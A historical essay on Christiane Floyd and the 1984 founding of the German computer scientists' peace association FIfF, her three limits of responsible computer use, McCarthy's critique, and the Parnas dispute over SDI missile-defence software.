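# Christiane Floyd and FIfF: German computer scientists, the peace movement and the limits of responsible computer use

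## How West German computer scientists came to found a peace association, 1979–1984

Christiane Floyd (born 1943) is an Austrian computer scientist. She held the chair of software engineering at the Technical University of Berlin from 1978, and in 1984 she became the first chair of FIfF, the Forum Informatiker für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility). FIfF is a German association whose members, mostly computer professionals, criticise the military and social uses of their own technology. It still exists and, according to its undated online profile, *Forum InformatikerInnen f. Frieden & Verantwortung*, has about 700 members.

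The association came out of the West German protest against nuclear missiles. Some documents survive from its first summer, but the evidence for who did what comes largely from participants' accounts written twenty to forty years later, which sometimes conflict.

### The missiles and the minutes

In the "double-track decision" of December 1979, the NATO governments agreed to station new American nuclear missiles in Western Europe unless arms talks with the Soviet Union, which was deploying its own SS-20 missiles, succeeded first. By 1983 the talks were making no progress and the missiles were due. Streibl (2009), in *Das Forum InformatikerInnen für Frieden und gesellschaftliche Verantwortung (FIfF) e.V.*, describes millions of West Germans signing petitions, marching, blockading and forming human chains, with a peak in the "hot autumn" of that year. He also counted five 1983 covers of the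 news magazine *Der Spiegel* on the missiles and the resistance to them, and four on surveillance and the census.

In Albertz, Albrecht-Heide and colleagues' *Say No* (1983), citizens of both German states told the Bundestag, the West German parliament, that a great majority of the population rejected the deployment. In the German text reproduced in German History in Documents and Images (1983), they also argued that the new missiles were an escalation rather than just a counterweight to the SS-20, because they could reach the Russian heartland in a few minutes with unprecedented accuracy. The Bundestag voted for deployment that November.

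Those few minutes made the missiles a matter for computer scientists. An intercontinental missile needs about half an hour to arrive, which leaves officers some time to compare sensors, telephone each other and wait. A missile fired from within Europe leaves almost no time. A government that fears losing its weapons and command posts in the first blow can absorb the strike and answer with whatever survives, or it can fire as soon as its sensors report an attack, which strategists call launch on warning. Launch on warning is dangerous because the government must decide before any warhead explodes, and an explosion is the only evidence that cannot be a computer error. If the warning is false, the "retaliation" is a first strike, the other side answers it, and a war begins by mistake.

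In the summer of 1983 computer scientists put this fear into an appeal, *Informatiker warnen vor dem programmierten Atomkrieg* (Computer scientists warn of programmed nuclear war). According to Hügel's *Atomkrieg aus Versehen* (2012), several thousand IT specialists signed it. Later that year five professors of computer science, physics and law went to the Federal Constitutional Court to try to end West Germany's part in building and running an early-warning and decision system for nuclear war in Europe.

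The complainants argued that NATO was operating and extending a computer network in West Germany so that it could answer a nuclear attack within the flight time of the incoming missiles. They said that a network that complex is unreliable in principle, and that errors in the North American warning system NORAD showed that a false alarm was likely. With minutes to decide, neither machines nor people could tell a real attack from an apparent one. They concluded that the government was violating their right to life by taking part. In October 1984 they added that, according to the data they had, officers at the middle level of decision-making dealt with a false alarm almost every day.

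The near-daily false alarms are good evidence that the machinery makes errors, but every one of them ended without a launch, presumably because somebody had time to see that it was false. The complaint therefore rests on whether the checks that had worked so far would still work when the flight time shrank. The judges ruled the complaint inadmissible without reaching this question. They reasoned that the size of the danger depended largely on the decisions of a foreign sovereign state and on shifting world politics, about which no court could establish verifiable findings in advance.

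The complaint also set off a quarrel inside the profession, which may have contributed as much to FIfF's founding as the legal case did. The complainants wanted to inform members of the Gesellschaft für Informatik (GI), the main German professional society, in the usual way, with an insert in its journal. The GI's board refused to distribute it. Hans-Jörg Kreowski, a theoretical computer scientist at Bremen and a founding member of FIfF, recalled in an editorial in FIfF-Kommunikation (2004) that some computer scientists saw this as censorship, and named the founding of FIfF as one consequence.

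Ulrike Erb, then a student at Kaiserslautern, remembers friction a year earlier. At the GI's annual conference there in October 1982, a session dealt with informatics "between military and civil applications", and Frank Barnaby, a former director of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, warned of a growing risk of a nuclear first strike. Erb writes in FIfF-Kommunikation's *40 Jahre FIfF* (2024) that the GI tolerated such discussions only reluctantly, and in her view this reluctance eventually led to FIfF. Both accounts come from FIfF's side, and neither includes the board's reasons. But they describe different incidents and reach the same conclusion, which makes it more plausible that people who wanted to talk about weapons felt they needed a separate forum.

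### Doctors, the census and an American model

Computer scientists were rather late to organise. Streibl lists West German peace groups of doctors, teachers and psychologists from 1982, and one of natural scientists from 1983, when more than 3,000 natural scientists protested against nuclear arms at a congress in Mainz. Members of these groups spoke as professionals and gave their expertise as the reason for speaking. Kreowski made a blunt case for computer scientists doing the same in *Neue Militärtechnik* (2012), an older text reprinted in FIfF's magazine. He argued that informatics had become a supplier of ideas for annihilation and had replaced physics as the leading one.

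The full population census planned for 1983 raised a second worry, about the state's use of personal data. After citizens complained, the Constitutional Court first suspended the census and then, on 15 December 1983, stopped it. The judges formulated a right to informational self-determination, under which people may in principle decide who learns and uses their personal data. They based this right on the constitution's protection of human dignity, and it has been a foundation of German arguments about data protection and surveillance ever since. Within about a year, the same court had both supported computer critics over databases and turned them away over nuclear war.

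The founders looked to the United States for the form of the new association. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began in 1981 as a mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, California, for people worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) traces how it grew. Severo Ornstein, who helped start the list, had worked early in his career on SAGE, a computerised air defence system. Researchers from Stanford joined, and the group chose its name in the summer of 1982 and registered as a non-profit organisation in early 1983.

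CPSR itself copied Physicians for Social Responsibility in arguing from technical expertise while holding a moral position, and in working through local chapters. CPSR's members disagreed about whether to say that military computing was wrong or only that it would not work.

The Germans acknowledged this influence in their founding declaration. It is less clear how much they borrowed beyond the idea and half the name. Like the Californian group, FIfF had regional groups from the start, but Kreowski's editorial traces these to peace initiatives that already existed in West German informatics departments, so this similarity may owe little to the Californian example.

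### Floyd before 1984

Floyd had taken no part in this. She studied mathematics in Vienna, took her doctorate in 1966 with a thesis in algebra, and then helped write a compiler for the programming language ALGOL at Siemens in Munich. From 1968 to 1973 she worked at Stanford on DENDRAL, Edward Feigenbaum's artificial intelligence project, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. She then returned to Munich to head methods development at the software company Softlab, where she had a large part in Maestro, which FIfF calls the world's first program development environment. These dates come from the laudatio by Britta Schinzel and Kreowski in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2021* (2022). In 1978 she took the Berlin chair, and the University of Hamburg's *Deutschlands erste Professorin für Informatik geht in den Ruhestand* (2008) describes her as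 Germany's first woman professor of informatics.

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had become the best-known critic of his own field, linked Floyd to the critics. He had fled Berlin with his family as a boy. Floyd met him at Stanford in 1972 and again when he returned to Germany as a visiting scholar between 1979 and 1981. In her contribution to Oberquelle's *Ehrendoktor Joseph Weizenbaum* (2003), she recalls that his Berlin seminar on transparency led Reinhard Keil, until then a compiler specialist, to join her research group. Four years later, Keil was one of the two people who brought her into FIfF.

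### 2 June 1984

By then there were local groups all over the country. Floyd remembers ones in Munich, Berlin, Darmstadt, Bonn, Dortmund, Hamburg and Bremen, some at universities and some among practitioners. She says the key group in founding FIfF was the one led by Helga Genrich at the GMD, a research centre for mathematics and data processing in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn.

Her fullest account is the *Ansprache zur Verleihung der Weizenbaum-Medaille 2021* (2022), her speech on receiving FIfF's highest award. She was living alone in Berlin with two small children and had a new professorship, so she had no time to be a peace activist. Keil and Michaela Reisin, her closest colleagues in the research group, had time for it. One day they told her that an association was about to start, and she immediately said she would join. They answered that this was not enough and that they needed her as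 chair. She thought it "quite a risk" but agreed.

About 250 computer professionals came to the founding meeting. Weizenbaum gave a rousing speech, and the meeting made him honorary chair to loud applause. Streibl notes that he and Alan Borning also represented CPSR there. The board election was routine, since the organisers had approached all the candidates beforehand. "I hardly knew anyone – hardly anyone knew me," Floyd said of it.

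Kreowski set out the forum's aims in the first newsletter, in August 1984. The forum was to investigate, criticise and publicise the use of computing in armaments and in preparing and waging war, show alternatives, and support local groups with similar aims. It would gradually also address the wider social responsibility of computer scientists, especially where computers destroyed jobs or served state control. He invited everyone willing to help disrupt the "unholy" tie between informatics and the military, using a German pun that turns "disrupt" into "destroy".

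Peter Löhr, a member of the founding board, explained the name in the same issue. "Peace" referred to what had prompted the founding and to the current focus of the work. "Social responsibility" meant that members would not limit their criticism to military uses, and that they also had to prove themselves on matters such as automation and data protection.

### Where the accounts differ

The meeting took place on 2 June 1984, according to the founding declaration printed that August. The *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported on the new initiative the following Monday, 4 June. Kreowski's 2004 editorial mistakenly puts the meeting in the autumn of 1984.

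The meeting probably took place at Bonn University, as the founders wrote in their declaration that same summer. Floyd's speech places it in a large lecture hall at the GMD, but she gave the speech 37 years later and reconstructed it in writing six months after that. She could easily have confused the two places, since Genrich's group worked at the GMD and Weizenbaum had been a guest there.

Schinzel and Kreowski say in the laudatio that Floyd took part in the founding as "initiator" and "driving force". Floyd, thanking them on the same occasion, said that they had praised her more than necessary, and that at first she had known little of what was going on. Her version is more convincing, because she had no motive to play down her role, she names the people who did the work, and her account of being recruited late as a candidate fits the prearranged election. Kreowski's account still deserves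 some weight, since he reported on the meeting at the time. He and Schinzel may have been thinking of what Floyd did once she was chair, but "initiator" better describes the part Genrich and the local groups played in founding FIfF.

Floyd calls the name her first contribution. She recalls that the plan was for a "Forum of computer scientists for peace", and that she suggested adding "and social responsibility". She thinks the others agreed mainly because the census had made data protection such an explosive topic. She gives no date for this, but in her account it comes after the election and the journey home.

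According to the founders' declaration in FIfF-Kommunikation's anniversary issue, however, the 250 founded the forum under its full name on 2 June. This proves that the full name was in use in August, but not quite that it was in use in June, because whoever drafted the text may have used the name current when they wrote.

Another detail in the same issue complicates Floyd's version. Streibl, drawing on Kreowski's 1984 report, mentions a discussion about whether "peace" should be in the name at all. Dropping the word would have made little sense if it were the name's only content, so the founders were probably already considering a wider name. Floyd may have made her suggestion before or during the meeting and misremembered when, or the members may have adopted it in the weeks before the newsletter appeared. Her wording is also inexact, since she gives the planned name with "InformatikerInnen",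 a form that includes women and that FIfF adopted only in 1988. Her claim to have suggested the phrase is credible, but its timing remains uncertain. The minutes of the meeting could settle the matter if someone produces them.

Floyd was not alone in this wider concern, although Schinzel and Kreowski credit her with seeing the whole of society where the other founders saw mostly armaments. As early as 4 June, the *Frankfurter Rundschau* reported that members also wanted to face their responsibility for automation and the jobs it destroyed, and Kreowski himself wrote about jobs and state control that August. Floyd's contribution was to work the concern out as a position, which she did at once in a ten-page paper for the same first newsletter.

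## Floyd's 1984 paper on three limits to computer use

Floyd wrote the paper to influence the direction of an association she hardly knew. In her 2021 speech, published in FIfF-Kommunikation's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2022), she recalls that she did not want FIfF to adopt some of the ideas circulating at its founding. She wanted it to work within informatics rather than against it, to follow no ideology or political direction, and not to become a forum for anti-Americanism. She herself wanted computer scientists to rethink their field.

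She does not say who held the views she was resisting. But her worry fits the summer of 1984, when a protest against American missiles could easily become a protest against America. Floyd had worked at Stanford, and FIfF's model and honorary chair both came from the United States. Her definitions of the limits mention no state, alliance or party, so they apply equally to Soviet and American warning computers.

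### From the newsletter to the GI's journal

The newsletter that carried the paper was an A5 booklet. According to Streibl, a team in Kaiserslautern put it together. The GI's journal Informatik-Spektrum reprinted the paper as Floyd's *Wo sind die Grenzen des verantwortbaren Computereinsatzes?* (1985) (Where are the limits of responsible computer use?), on pages 3 to 6 of its February issue, under the label "Die Stellungnahme" (the statement). Ten of the newsletter's pages fit onto roughly four of the journal's larger ones, so the GI's readers probably got most or all of the text.

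Floyd remembers a great response and much discussion, and she thinks the reprint made the paper's position legitimate within informatics. This was a real change for the GI, whose board had earlier refused to distribute the insert about the constitutional complaint. Thomas Barthel, a Hamburg programmer who also helped found FIfF, tells a similar story in Oberquelle's volume. Around 1979 he helped run a conference where the speakers included typesetters who had lost their trade to computers and car workers who were resisting the monitoring of their performance. Afterwards, he says, the GI's president let the organisers know that informatics should not concern itself with these people any further.

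On the other hand, printing a statement shows only that a journal's editors think the view deserves a hearing. Floyd's general principles were also easier to print than a lawsuit against the government. Schinzel and Kreowski write in their laudatio in FIfF-Kommunikation that her ideas met with a lot of incomprehension at first, although they mean her work as a whole. So "legitimate" seems about right, provided it isn't taken to mean "accepted". A computer scientist could now hold this position without stepping outside the profession, which is what Floyd had wanted for FIfF.

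### Weizenbaum's two theses

Floyd names Weizenbaum as the source of one of her limits. She says in her talk in Oberquelle's volume that she read his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) only in the early 1980s. She had already heard part of it in 1972, when Weizenbaum gave a talk at Stanford from what became his chapter on hackers. Floyd discreetly looked around the hall during the talk, because everyone he was describing seemed to be there.

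Early in the book, Weizenbaum reduces its main arguments to two theses. The first is that a human being is not a machine, and the second is that people should not use computers for some tasks, whether or not computers can do them. The second thesis separates him from critics who only doubted the technology, because he would object even if the machine worked perfectly.

Weizenbaum criticized what he called the imperialism of instrumental reason. Instrumental reason means seeking the most effective means to an end without examining the end itself. He wanted people to use science and technology rationally and to bring ethical thinking into the planning of research, and he insisted that he was not attacking reason as such. The German edition's title means "The power of computers and the powerlessness of reason", and Floyd thinks somebody changed the meaning deliberately, perhaps to suit German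 philosophical debate. Readers who knew only that title could easily have taken Weizenbaum for an enemy of computer science, and Floyd was trying to keep people from seeing FIfF that way.

### What kind of claim each limit makes

In their laudatio, Schinzel and Kreowski quote the sentence in which Floyd defines each limit, but they end each quotation with an ellipsis, leaving out her elaboration.

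Floyd sees a professional limit where people use computers because they wrongly trust what programs can do. This is an empirical claim about the gap between what a program can do and what its users think it can do. Tests, failure records and evidence of what users believe all help to assess it. People cross the limit even with a very good program if they rely on it for something it cannot do, but not with a mediocre one that everybody involved knows is mediocre.

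Some of the evidence concerns large programs in general. Barthel had always blamed himself for never finding the last errors in his programs. Then, in 1971, he heard Weizenbaum say in a Hamburg lecture that complex programs could not be finished without errors. If that is right, more careful programmers and later deadlines will not eliminate every error, and it is a mistake to trust a sufficiently complex program completely, even if no one has yet found a fault in it. The software engineer David Parnas made a similar argument against missile defence in 1985.

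People reach the interpersonal limit when they use computers because they wrongly equate human beings with machines. They may treat a program as a person, or they may treat a person as a component, which is roughly what the car workers at Barthel's conference were complaining about.

This is a claim about what human beings are, and it is harder to settle with evidence. Neuroscience can show where the comparison breaks down. Reinhard Keil, for example, cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio for the view that mental abilities cannot be separated from the body as software can from hardware. But deciding whether such a difference matters for a given job requires a further judgement.

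When Floyd writes "wrongly", she also settles a question that many researchers in artificial intelligence considered open. Bernd Neumann, who came to Hamburg from MIT in 1971, remembers wanting to clear away old prejudices about human thinking. He cites the objection, which Alan Turing had mocked, that thinking machines would be dreadful, so we should believe that they are impossible. If a relationship depends on a capacity such as understanding, Floyd's limit would not apply to a machine that acquired it. But no improvement in machines would make a difference if the relationship requires another human being.

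Floyd places the moral and political limit where people use computers to attempt what nobody may do without them. This is a moral claim that hardly anyone would deny: if an act is wrong, giving it to a computer does not make it right. How well a program performs does not change the limit, and evidence matters only where it changes the judgement of the act itself, for instance by showing whom the act harms. Floyd's wording fits this reading, since she writes that she "sees" the professional and interpersonal limits but that the moral ones are "to be drawn".

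Floyd attributes the moral limit to Weizenbaum, but her version is narrower than his thesis. He held that computers should not do certain tasks even where people may do them. Floyd, at least in the quoted sentence, excludes only tasks that people may not do either. The rest of his thesis has to fall under her interpersonal limit, which is close to his other thesis, that a human being is not a machine.

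### Two illustrations

One example is a computer that would launch nuclear missiles on its own as soon as its sensors indicated an attack. The professional limit applies first, and the five professors whose complaint Hügel describes objected on this ground. Nobody can test such a system in a real nuclear attack, so even a long record without a mistake would justify only limited trust.

If the sensors never erred, the professional objection would disappear, but the interpersonal one would remain. An officer can doubt what the screen shows or refuse to fire. Anyone who replaces the officer with a program assumes that the officer's judgement was only a slower form of calculation.

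If it is wrong to kill millions of civilians in retaliation, it is also wrong to have a program do it, and the moral limit applies. A supporter of deterrence would answer that a government may threaten retaliation because the threat prevents war. Floyd's scheme cannot settle that dispute, but it shows that the two sides can still cooperate on the risk of false alarms, which a supporter of deterrence has every reason to fear. In Floyd's terms, the dispute inside CPSR over military computing was about which of these limits to argue from.

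A program that acts as a psychotherapist is a different case. Weizenbaum's ELIZA, from the 1960s, held typed conversations by following a script. Its best-known script imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who reflected patients' statements back to them. The program picked out a keyword and turned the user's sentence into a question or a prompt to go on, which required no understanding of the subject. Klaus Brunnstein and Horst Oberquelle write in Oberquelle's volume that users nevertheless took these conversations seriously, and that psychologists thought they could automate part of counselling this way. According to ben-Aaron's *Weizenbaum examines computers and society* (1985), this reaction moved Weizenbaum to write his book.

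ELIZA crossed the professional limit because some users trusted it in the mistaken belief that it understood them. A much better program might not cross it, if trials showed that its patients recovered as well as other patients. Whether it would still cross the interpersonal limit depends on what therapy is. Good trial results would satisfy someone who regards therapy as a way of producing recovery, but not someone who thinks it consists in one person understanding another. The moral limit, as Floyd words it, does not apply, because it is acceptable for people to practise psychotherapy. Weizenbaum would still have objected, so the difference between his thesis and her wording matters in practice here.

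### Where the scheme runs out

The professional limit shifts as programs improve. Engineers can check claims about this limit, which makes it useful in arguing with them, but critics who rely on it alone will have to withdraw their objection once the program works. Floyd said in 2003 that the old arguments in Weizenbaum's book were technically obsolete, but that his basic ideas still held. Andrea Knaut and Stefan Ullrich make a related point in their introduction to a reprinted Weizenbaum essay in FIfF-Kommunikation (2022). They want computer scientists to ask "Do we really need this?" before asking how to make it safe, and to be ready to refuse some software from the start. They add that design steps and test criteria alone cannot capture such a commitment.

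The moral limit does not shift in this way, but applying it requires a judgement that the limit itself does not supply. It works well where people already agree. Neumann describes a Hamburg project on computer dialogue in which a simulated hotel manager praised a room far too highly to a prospective guest. Brunnstein attacked this vehemently. The researchers shrugged off the criticism, since they were only studying how to conduct a dialogue, but Neumann agrees that nobody should put such a system into service. A human hotel manager should not mislead guests either, so the limit is easy to apply here. People disagree about nuclear deterrence, so applying the limit there only restates the dispute.

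Floyd's moral limit is even less help with acts that hardly existed before computers. A clerk may read one citizen's file, but linking millions of files in seconds is a different act. There may be no settled rule about doing that by hand, because nobody could. The judges in the census case had needed a new right to deal with this kind of problem. The moral limit therefore gives the least guidance on data protection, which was one of the reasons for FIfF's longer name.

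Floyd's definitions also concern the use of computers and barely address research. Neumann remembers Hamburg students asking whether anyone should keep working on pattern recognition when cruise missiles navigated by comparing radar readings of the terrain with a stored relief map. The students could also name beneficial uses, so a ban on the subject did not seem justified. That is a reasonable conclusion about a whole field, but it leaves individual researchers to work out what they are responsible for when they can foresee a bad use they cannot control. Weizenbaum expected more of them, since he wanted ethical thinking in the planning of research as well.

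### McCarthy and the harm of doing without

John McCarthy, the Stanford computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", thought that critics of this kind considered only half of the problem. He was writing about CPSR and the American debate on computer risks, and did not mention Floyd or FIfF. But his objection applies to any account of responsibility that consists of limits.

In *Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility*, a draft of December 1984, McCarthy argued that professionals are also responsible for recognising how computers could improve society and for helping to bring this about. He thought most organisations used computers to do their old work more cheaply and with less skilled staff, and seldom asked how employees, customers or students could benefit. He proposed an association to promote such uses, starting with a way to stop people practising on bogus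 medical and legal degrees. He suggested calling it "Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility", a name CPSR was already using.

McCarthy was sharper in *The risks of not using computers*, a message of 7 September 1985. He argued that not using a technology can do real harm, but that it takes imagination to see it. In his example, campaigners delay the linking of police databases, and an officer who stops a wanted murderer for a traffic offence lets him go because the warrant is in another system. If the man kills again, nobody will blame the missing connection, let alone sue the campaigners. McCarthy asked whether an organisation that wins such a delay in court is morally or legally liable for the deaths that follow. He concluded that too many computer people imagined that their responsibility consisted "solely of imagining risks".

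Besides the hypothetical murderer, McCarthy described a case of his own. When someone stole his wallet in 1979, American Express, which had an online system, gave him a new card number during the call. Visa's clerk had to look him up on microfiche and call back, and Visa then issued a new number without cancelling the old one. Under the older method of batch processing, a clerk wrote down a complaint, somebody else punched it onto a card, and any mistake meant the customer got the same wrong bill again. McCarthy thought computer professionals who claimed social responsibility should take an interest in such problems, because their knowledge was actually relevant to them.

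McCarthy is right that the professional limit is one-sided. Floyd's definition covers only misplaced trust, but people can also distrust a program wrongly. She could reply that a paper about limits does not have to list benefits, and that she spent her working life developing software. McCarthy's argument is weaker against the moral limit, where he relies on a prior moral judgement as much as Floyd does. In the police example, he calls the civil liberties objection "specious" and counts only the lives lost. If the objection is sound, one has to weigh those deaths against a right, and McCarthy offers no way of doing that.

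### Simple principles and a stricter rule

In a 2014 greeting for FIfF's anniversary, which Schinzel and Kreowski quote, Floyd described her principles as simple and timeless but conceded some of the difficulty of applying them. Doing so required deep specialist knowledge to assess demanding technologies and the ability to work with other disciplines. It also required setting out the legal framework and finding political strategies for getting results.

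The word "timeless" is defensible even for the professional limit, because trusting a program too much will always be a mistake, although the threshold changes. Floyd's list is also franker than a plea for more expertise would have been, because technical knowledge can show whether trust is misplaced but not whether an act is wrong. By including law and politics, she allowed for decisions that computer scientists cannot make alone.

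Others in her circle wanted a rule that needs less interpretation. Schinzel and Kreowski report in FIfF-Kommunikation that they, together with Michaela Reisin and others, demanded that computers leave all decisions to human beings. This is stricter than any of Floyd's limits because it would still apply, however much software improved, to a program that works perfectly, that nobody mistakes for a person and that does nothing a human being may not do.

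It is unclear what counts as a "decision". A program that rejects a wrong password decides something in a trivial sense, and presumably nobody meant to forbid that. But a person may also formally make a decision whose outcome the computer has already determined. Schinzel and Kreowski regret that decision support and hidden decisions inside online platforms have become a topic at all.

In McCarthy's example, the clerk at American Express was clearly in charge because the system showed her errors at once and let her correct them. An officer who has a few minutes to confirm an alarm on a screen, and no other source of information, formally satisfies the same rule. Distinguishing the two cases requires knowing how much time and independent information the person has, and whether they can refuse.

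## The dispute over missile defence software, 1985–1987

In March 1983 US President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), was to develop a system of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, to destroy Soviet missiles in flight. Opponents called it "Star Wars".

Pentagon advisers described the timetable of such a battle in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985). A missile's engines burn for a few minutes, when it is hot, fragile and easy to find. It then releases a carrier that sends about ten warheads on separate paths, and future carriers could release decoys as well. Warheads and decoys coast through space together for 20 to 30 minutes. They are easy to tell apart once they reach the atmosphere, but the defenders may then have only 40 seconds.

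If the defenders missed the first few minutes of an attack by a thousand missiles, they would face about ten thousand warheads. The software would have to detect the launches, calculate where each object was heading, pick out the decoys, assign a weapon to each target, aim it, check whether it had hit and, if necessary, fire again. The weapons would orbit the Earth. One with a range of 2,000 kilometres covers about 2.5 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if the missiles were launched from a single area, nearly all the weapons would be out of range.

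In her 2021 speech in FIfF-Kommunikation, Floyd recalled a plan to recognise and destroy missiles without human intervention. She called it a dream that started from an illusion of absolute security and a misguided faith in what science and technology can do. This is close to the professional limit she described in 1984, misplaced trust in programs, so she probably thought much the same at the time. But she chose these words decades later, and others made the detailed technical case in the 1980s. Kreowski (1987), in *Informatik und Militär*, listed critical writing on SDI by several people, including an unpublished manuscript co-written by Floyd's colleague Michaela Reisin, but nothing by Floyd.

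### A panel in Berlin and a resignation

In 1985 Floyd and her colleague Hartmut Ehrig held the TAPSOFT conference at the Technical University of Berlin for researchers in software engineering and theoretical computer science. She managed to get a panel discussion on responsibility into the programme, and FIfF's Berlin group organised it. About 200 people took part.

David Parnas was in the audience. Colleagues admired his research but criticised him for advising the US Navy. By Floyd's account, he argued forcefully that scientists should offer professional rather than political criticism. This did not satisfy the Berliners, and when they asked why he did not resign from the Navy, he replied that he could only do that once.

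Parnas resigned from SDI's advisory panel on battle-management computing on 28 June 1985. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) contains eight short essays that he wrote as a member of the panel and submitted with his resignation. Mohr (1985) reported in the New York Times article *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* that Parnas was one of nine scientists whom the SDI office had asked to serve at $1,000 a day, and that he remained a consultant to the Navy. Parnas confirmed in an interview, *Professor Parnas Strikes Back at the Star-Warriors* (1987), that he had kept his Navy work. He had expected to lose all his military contracts and was surprised when he did not. Floyd remembers the events differently. In her account, he politely declined an invitation to work on SDI in a leading position, in an open letter to the US government, and stopped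 advising the Navy at the same time.

Floyd also believes he was already planning to leave the panel when he spoke in Berlin. But the conference met in March and the Pentagon didn't invite him to join until May, so this cannot be right. His reply was probably a general remark about resigning, which seemed like a hint after he resigned.

The idea that Parnas declined to join the panel, rather than resigning from it, may come from the title of an article he wrote for German readers, *Warum ich an SDI nicht mitarbeite* (Why I am not working on SDI, 1987), which fits either account. It appeared in Informatik-Spektrum, the journal that had reprinted Floyd's position paper two years earlier. The difference matters because Parnas had attended the panel's first meeting and heard the case for the project, so nobody could accuse him of rejecting it unheard.

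### Parnas's argument

Parnas started from the point that software is harder to test than the products of older kinds of engineering. If a slightly heavier load bends a beam slightly more, an engineer can test a few loads and infer what happens in between. Programmers can't do this, because a tiny change in the input can completely change a program's behaviour, and a large program has too many possible states to test them all. They therefore work by trial and error. Companies release a program when their testers are finding new faults slowly enough, and then fix the faults that users find.

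Trial and error would not work for SDI software. Programmers would have to make assumptions about the characteristics of Soviet missiles and decoys, since these determine how the software recognises a target, how often it takes a reading and how it filters out noise. The Soviet Union could change some of those characteristics on the day of the attack, so Parnas expected "subtle but fatal errors".

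Nobody could find these errors in advance by testing the system under realistic conditions, because that would take a nuclear attack. Programmers of military aircraft software test even minor changes on the ground and then in flight, in conditions close to battle, yet faults still appear in combat.

There would also be no time to repair the software during a missile attack, which might be over in 30 minutes. The armed forces were used to repairing software in the field. Programmers flew out to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

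The software would also have to meet fixed deadlines, since a correct aim is useless once the missile has passed. Programmers usually guarantee deadlines by calculating the heaviest possible load and building a schedule for it into the program. Here the attacker would determine the load by choosing the number of missiles and decoys.

The attacker would also affect how much of the system was left to carry that load. Parnas knew of programs that kept working when parts of a system failed, but only under four conditions: the engineers could predict the likely failures from experience, the failures were rare and independent of each other, the system had spare capacity, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold if an enemy were shooting at the sensors and jamming the links between them.

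Finally, this would be the largest software project anyone had attempted, and it would join many sensors and weapons whose own programs kept changing.

Parnas concluded that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". The system might work perfectly the first time, but nobody would have good grounds for expecting it to. In *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* (1986) he argued that a government that cannot trust its missile defence cannot give up deterrence, so SDI could not end the fear of nuclear weapons. He sometimes went further, and told the Los Angeles Times that he would stake his professional reputation on the research failing. The essays give stronger support to his claim that the software could not be trusted than to this prediction.

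### The reply from the panel he left

The remaining panel members met for 17 days that summer and reported in December as the Eastport Study Group. They thanked Parnas by name and accepted much of his argument, including that all useful systems contain software errors and that nobody could test the whole defence except in a war. They also thought that the contractors' designs they had seen required software too complex to build successfully.

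Even so, the panel judged the software feasible with technology that could exist within several years, provided that the designers planned the whole defence around it. It wanted a decentralised system in which groups of orbiting weapons would fight largely on their own. Two groups might then waste shots on the same missile, but the panel estimated that tight coordination improved performance by only about 20 per cent. In return, an error in one group would be less likely to spread, and engineers could infer how the whole system would perform from tests of a small part. The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* made the same case for many small computers over one central system.

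The panel compared this with America's nuclear missiles, which nobody had ever fired all at once either. If one type of missile hits its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners can expect roughly that rate in a war, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's.

Parnas's essays predate the report, but his condition that failures be independent is a good answer to it. If every group runs the same program and it misclassifies a new decoy as a warhead, all the groups make the error at once. The panel suggested having several teams write different versions, but it also wanted research into whether programmers tend to make the same errors. All the teams would also be working from the same guesses about Soviet decoys. Simulation, which Commander James Offutt of the SDI office relied on in his interview with Mohr, has the same weakness, because it can only include attacks that somebody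 has thought of.

The comparison with missiles is also misleading because a deterrent and a shield need different success rates. A rate of 16 in 20 is ample for a deterrent, which only has to threaten terrible damage, but a shield that stopped 16 of every 20 warheads would let 2,000 out of 10,000 through. The panel did not expect early versions to be nearly perfect, but hoped they would make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Parnas's argument is much weaker against this goal, since a shield of doubtful reliability might still create that uncertainty. He was testing Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, which the panel hardly defended.

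### What better programming tools would change

Parnas also assessed three technologies, as they stood in 1985, that might have rescued the project. He distrusted the kind of artificial intelligence then in fashion, in which programmers wrote down experts' rules of thumb and added a rule whenever a case went wrong. He considered "automatic programming" a grand name for writing in a higher-level language than before. He had seen mathematical proofs that a program is correct only for programs of well under 500 lines.

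Much of this is out of date. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code. In 2026 AI models write most of the code at the leading AI companies, often from instructions in ordinary language, and they find difficult mathematical proofs that computers then check. These models learn from data, so Parnas's objection to hand-written rules does not apply to them, but his complaint that one never knows when such a program will fail still partly applies.

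The step about size is therefore weaker than it was. So is the step about repairs, because an AI model might correct faulty code within minutes, though the new code would go into battle without a realistic test. The other steps never depended on programming tools. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but nobody can write a reliable specification for recognising a decoy that the enemy has kept secret. Even with better tools, the defenders could not rehearse the battle, and the attacker would still decide how heavily to load the system and which computers to destroy.

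### False alarms and an imagined war

The existing early-warning system provided some evidence of how such software behaves in use. On 9 November 1979, screens at the warning centre NORAD showed a massive Soviet attack because data from a simulated one had entered the live system. In June 1980, a faulty chip twice caused false reports of missiles. Each time, officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found nothing and called off the alert.

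These alarms support Parnas, because they came from a system that people had used and corrected for years. SDI would also have left officers less time to check an alarm. The 1979 alarm also raises a problem for the Eastport panel's proposal to keep testing the finished defence by feeding simulated data through it. Such tests might well be worth running, but they would add another possible source of error.

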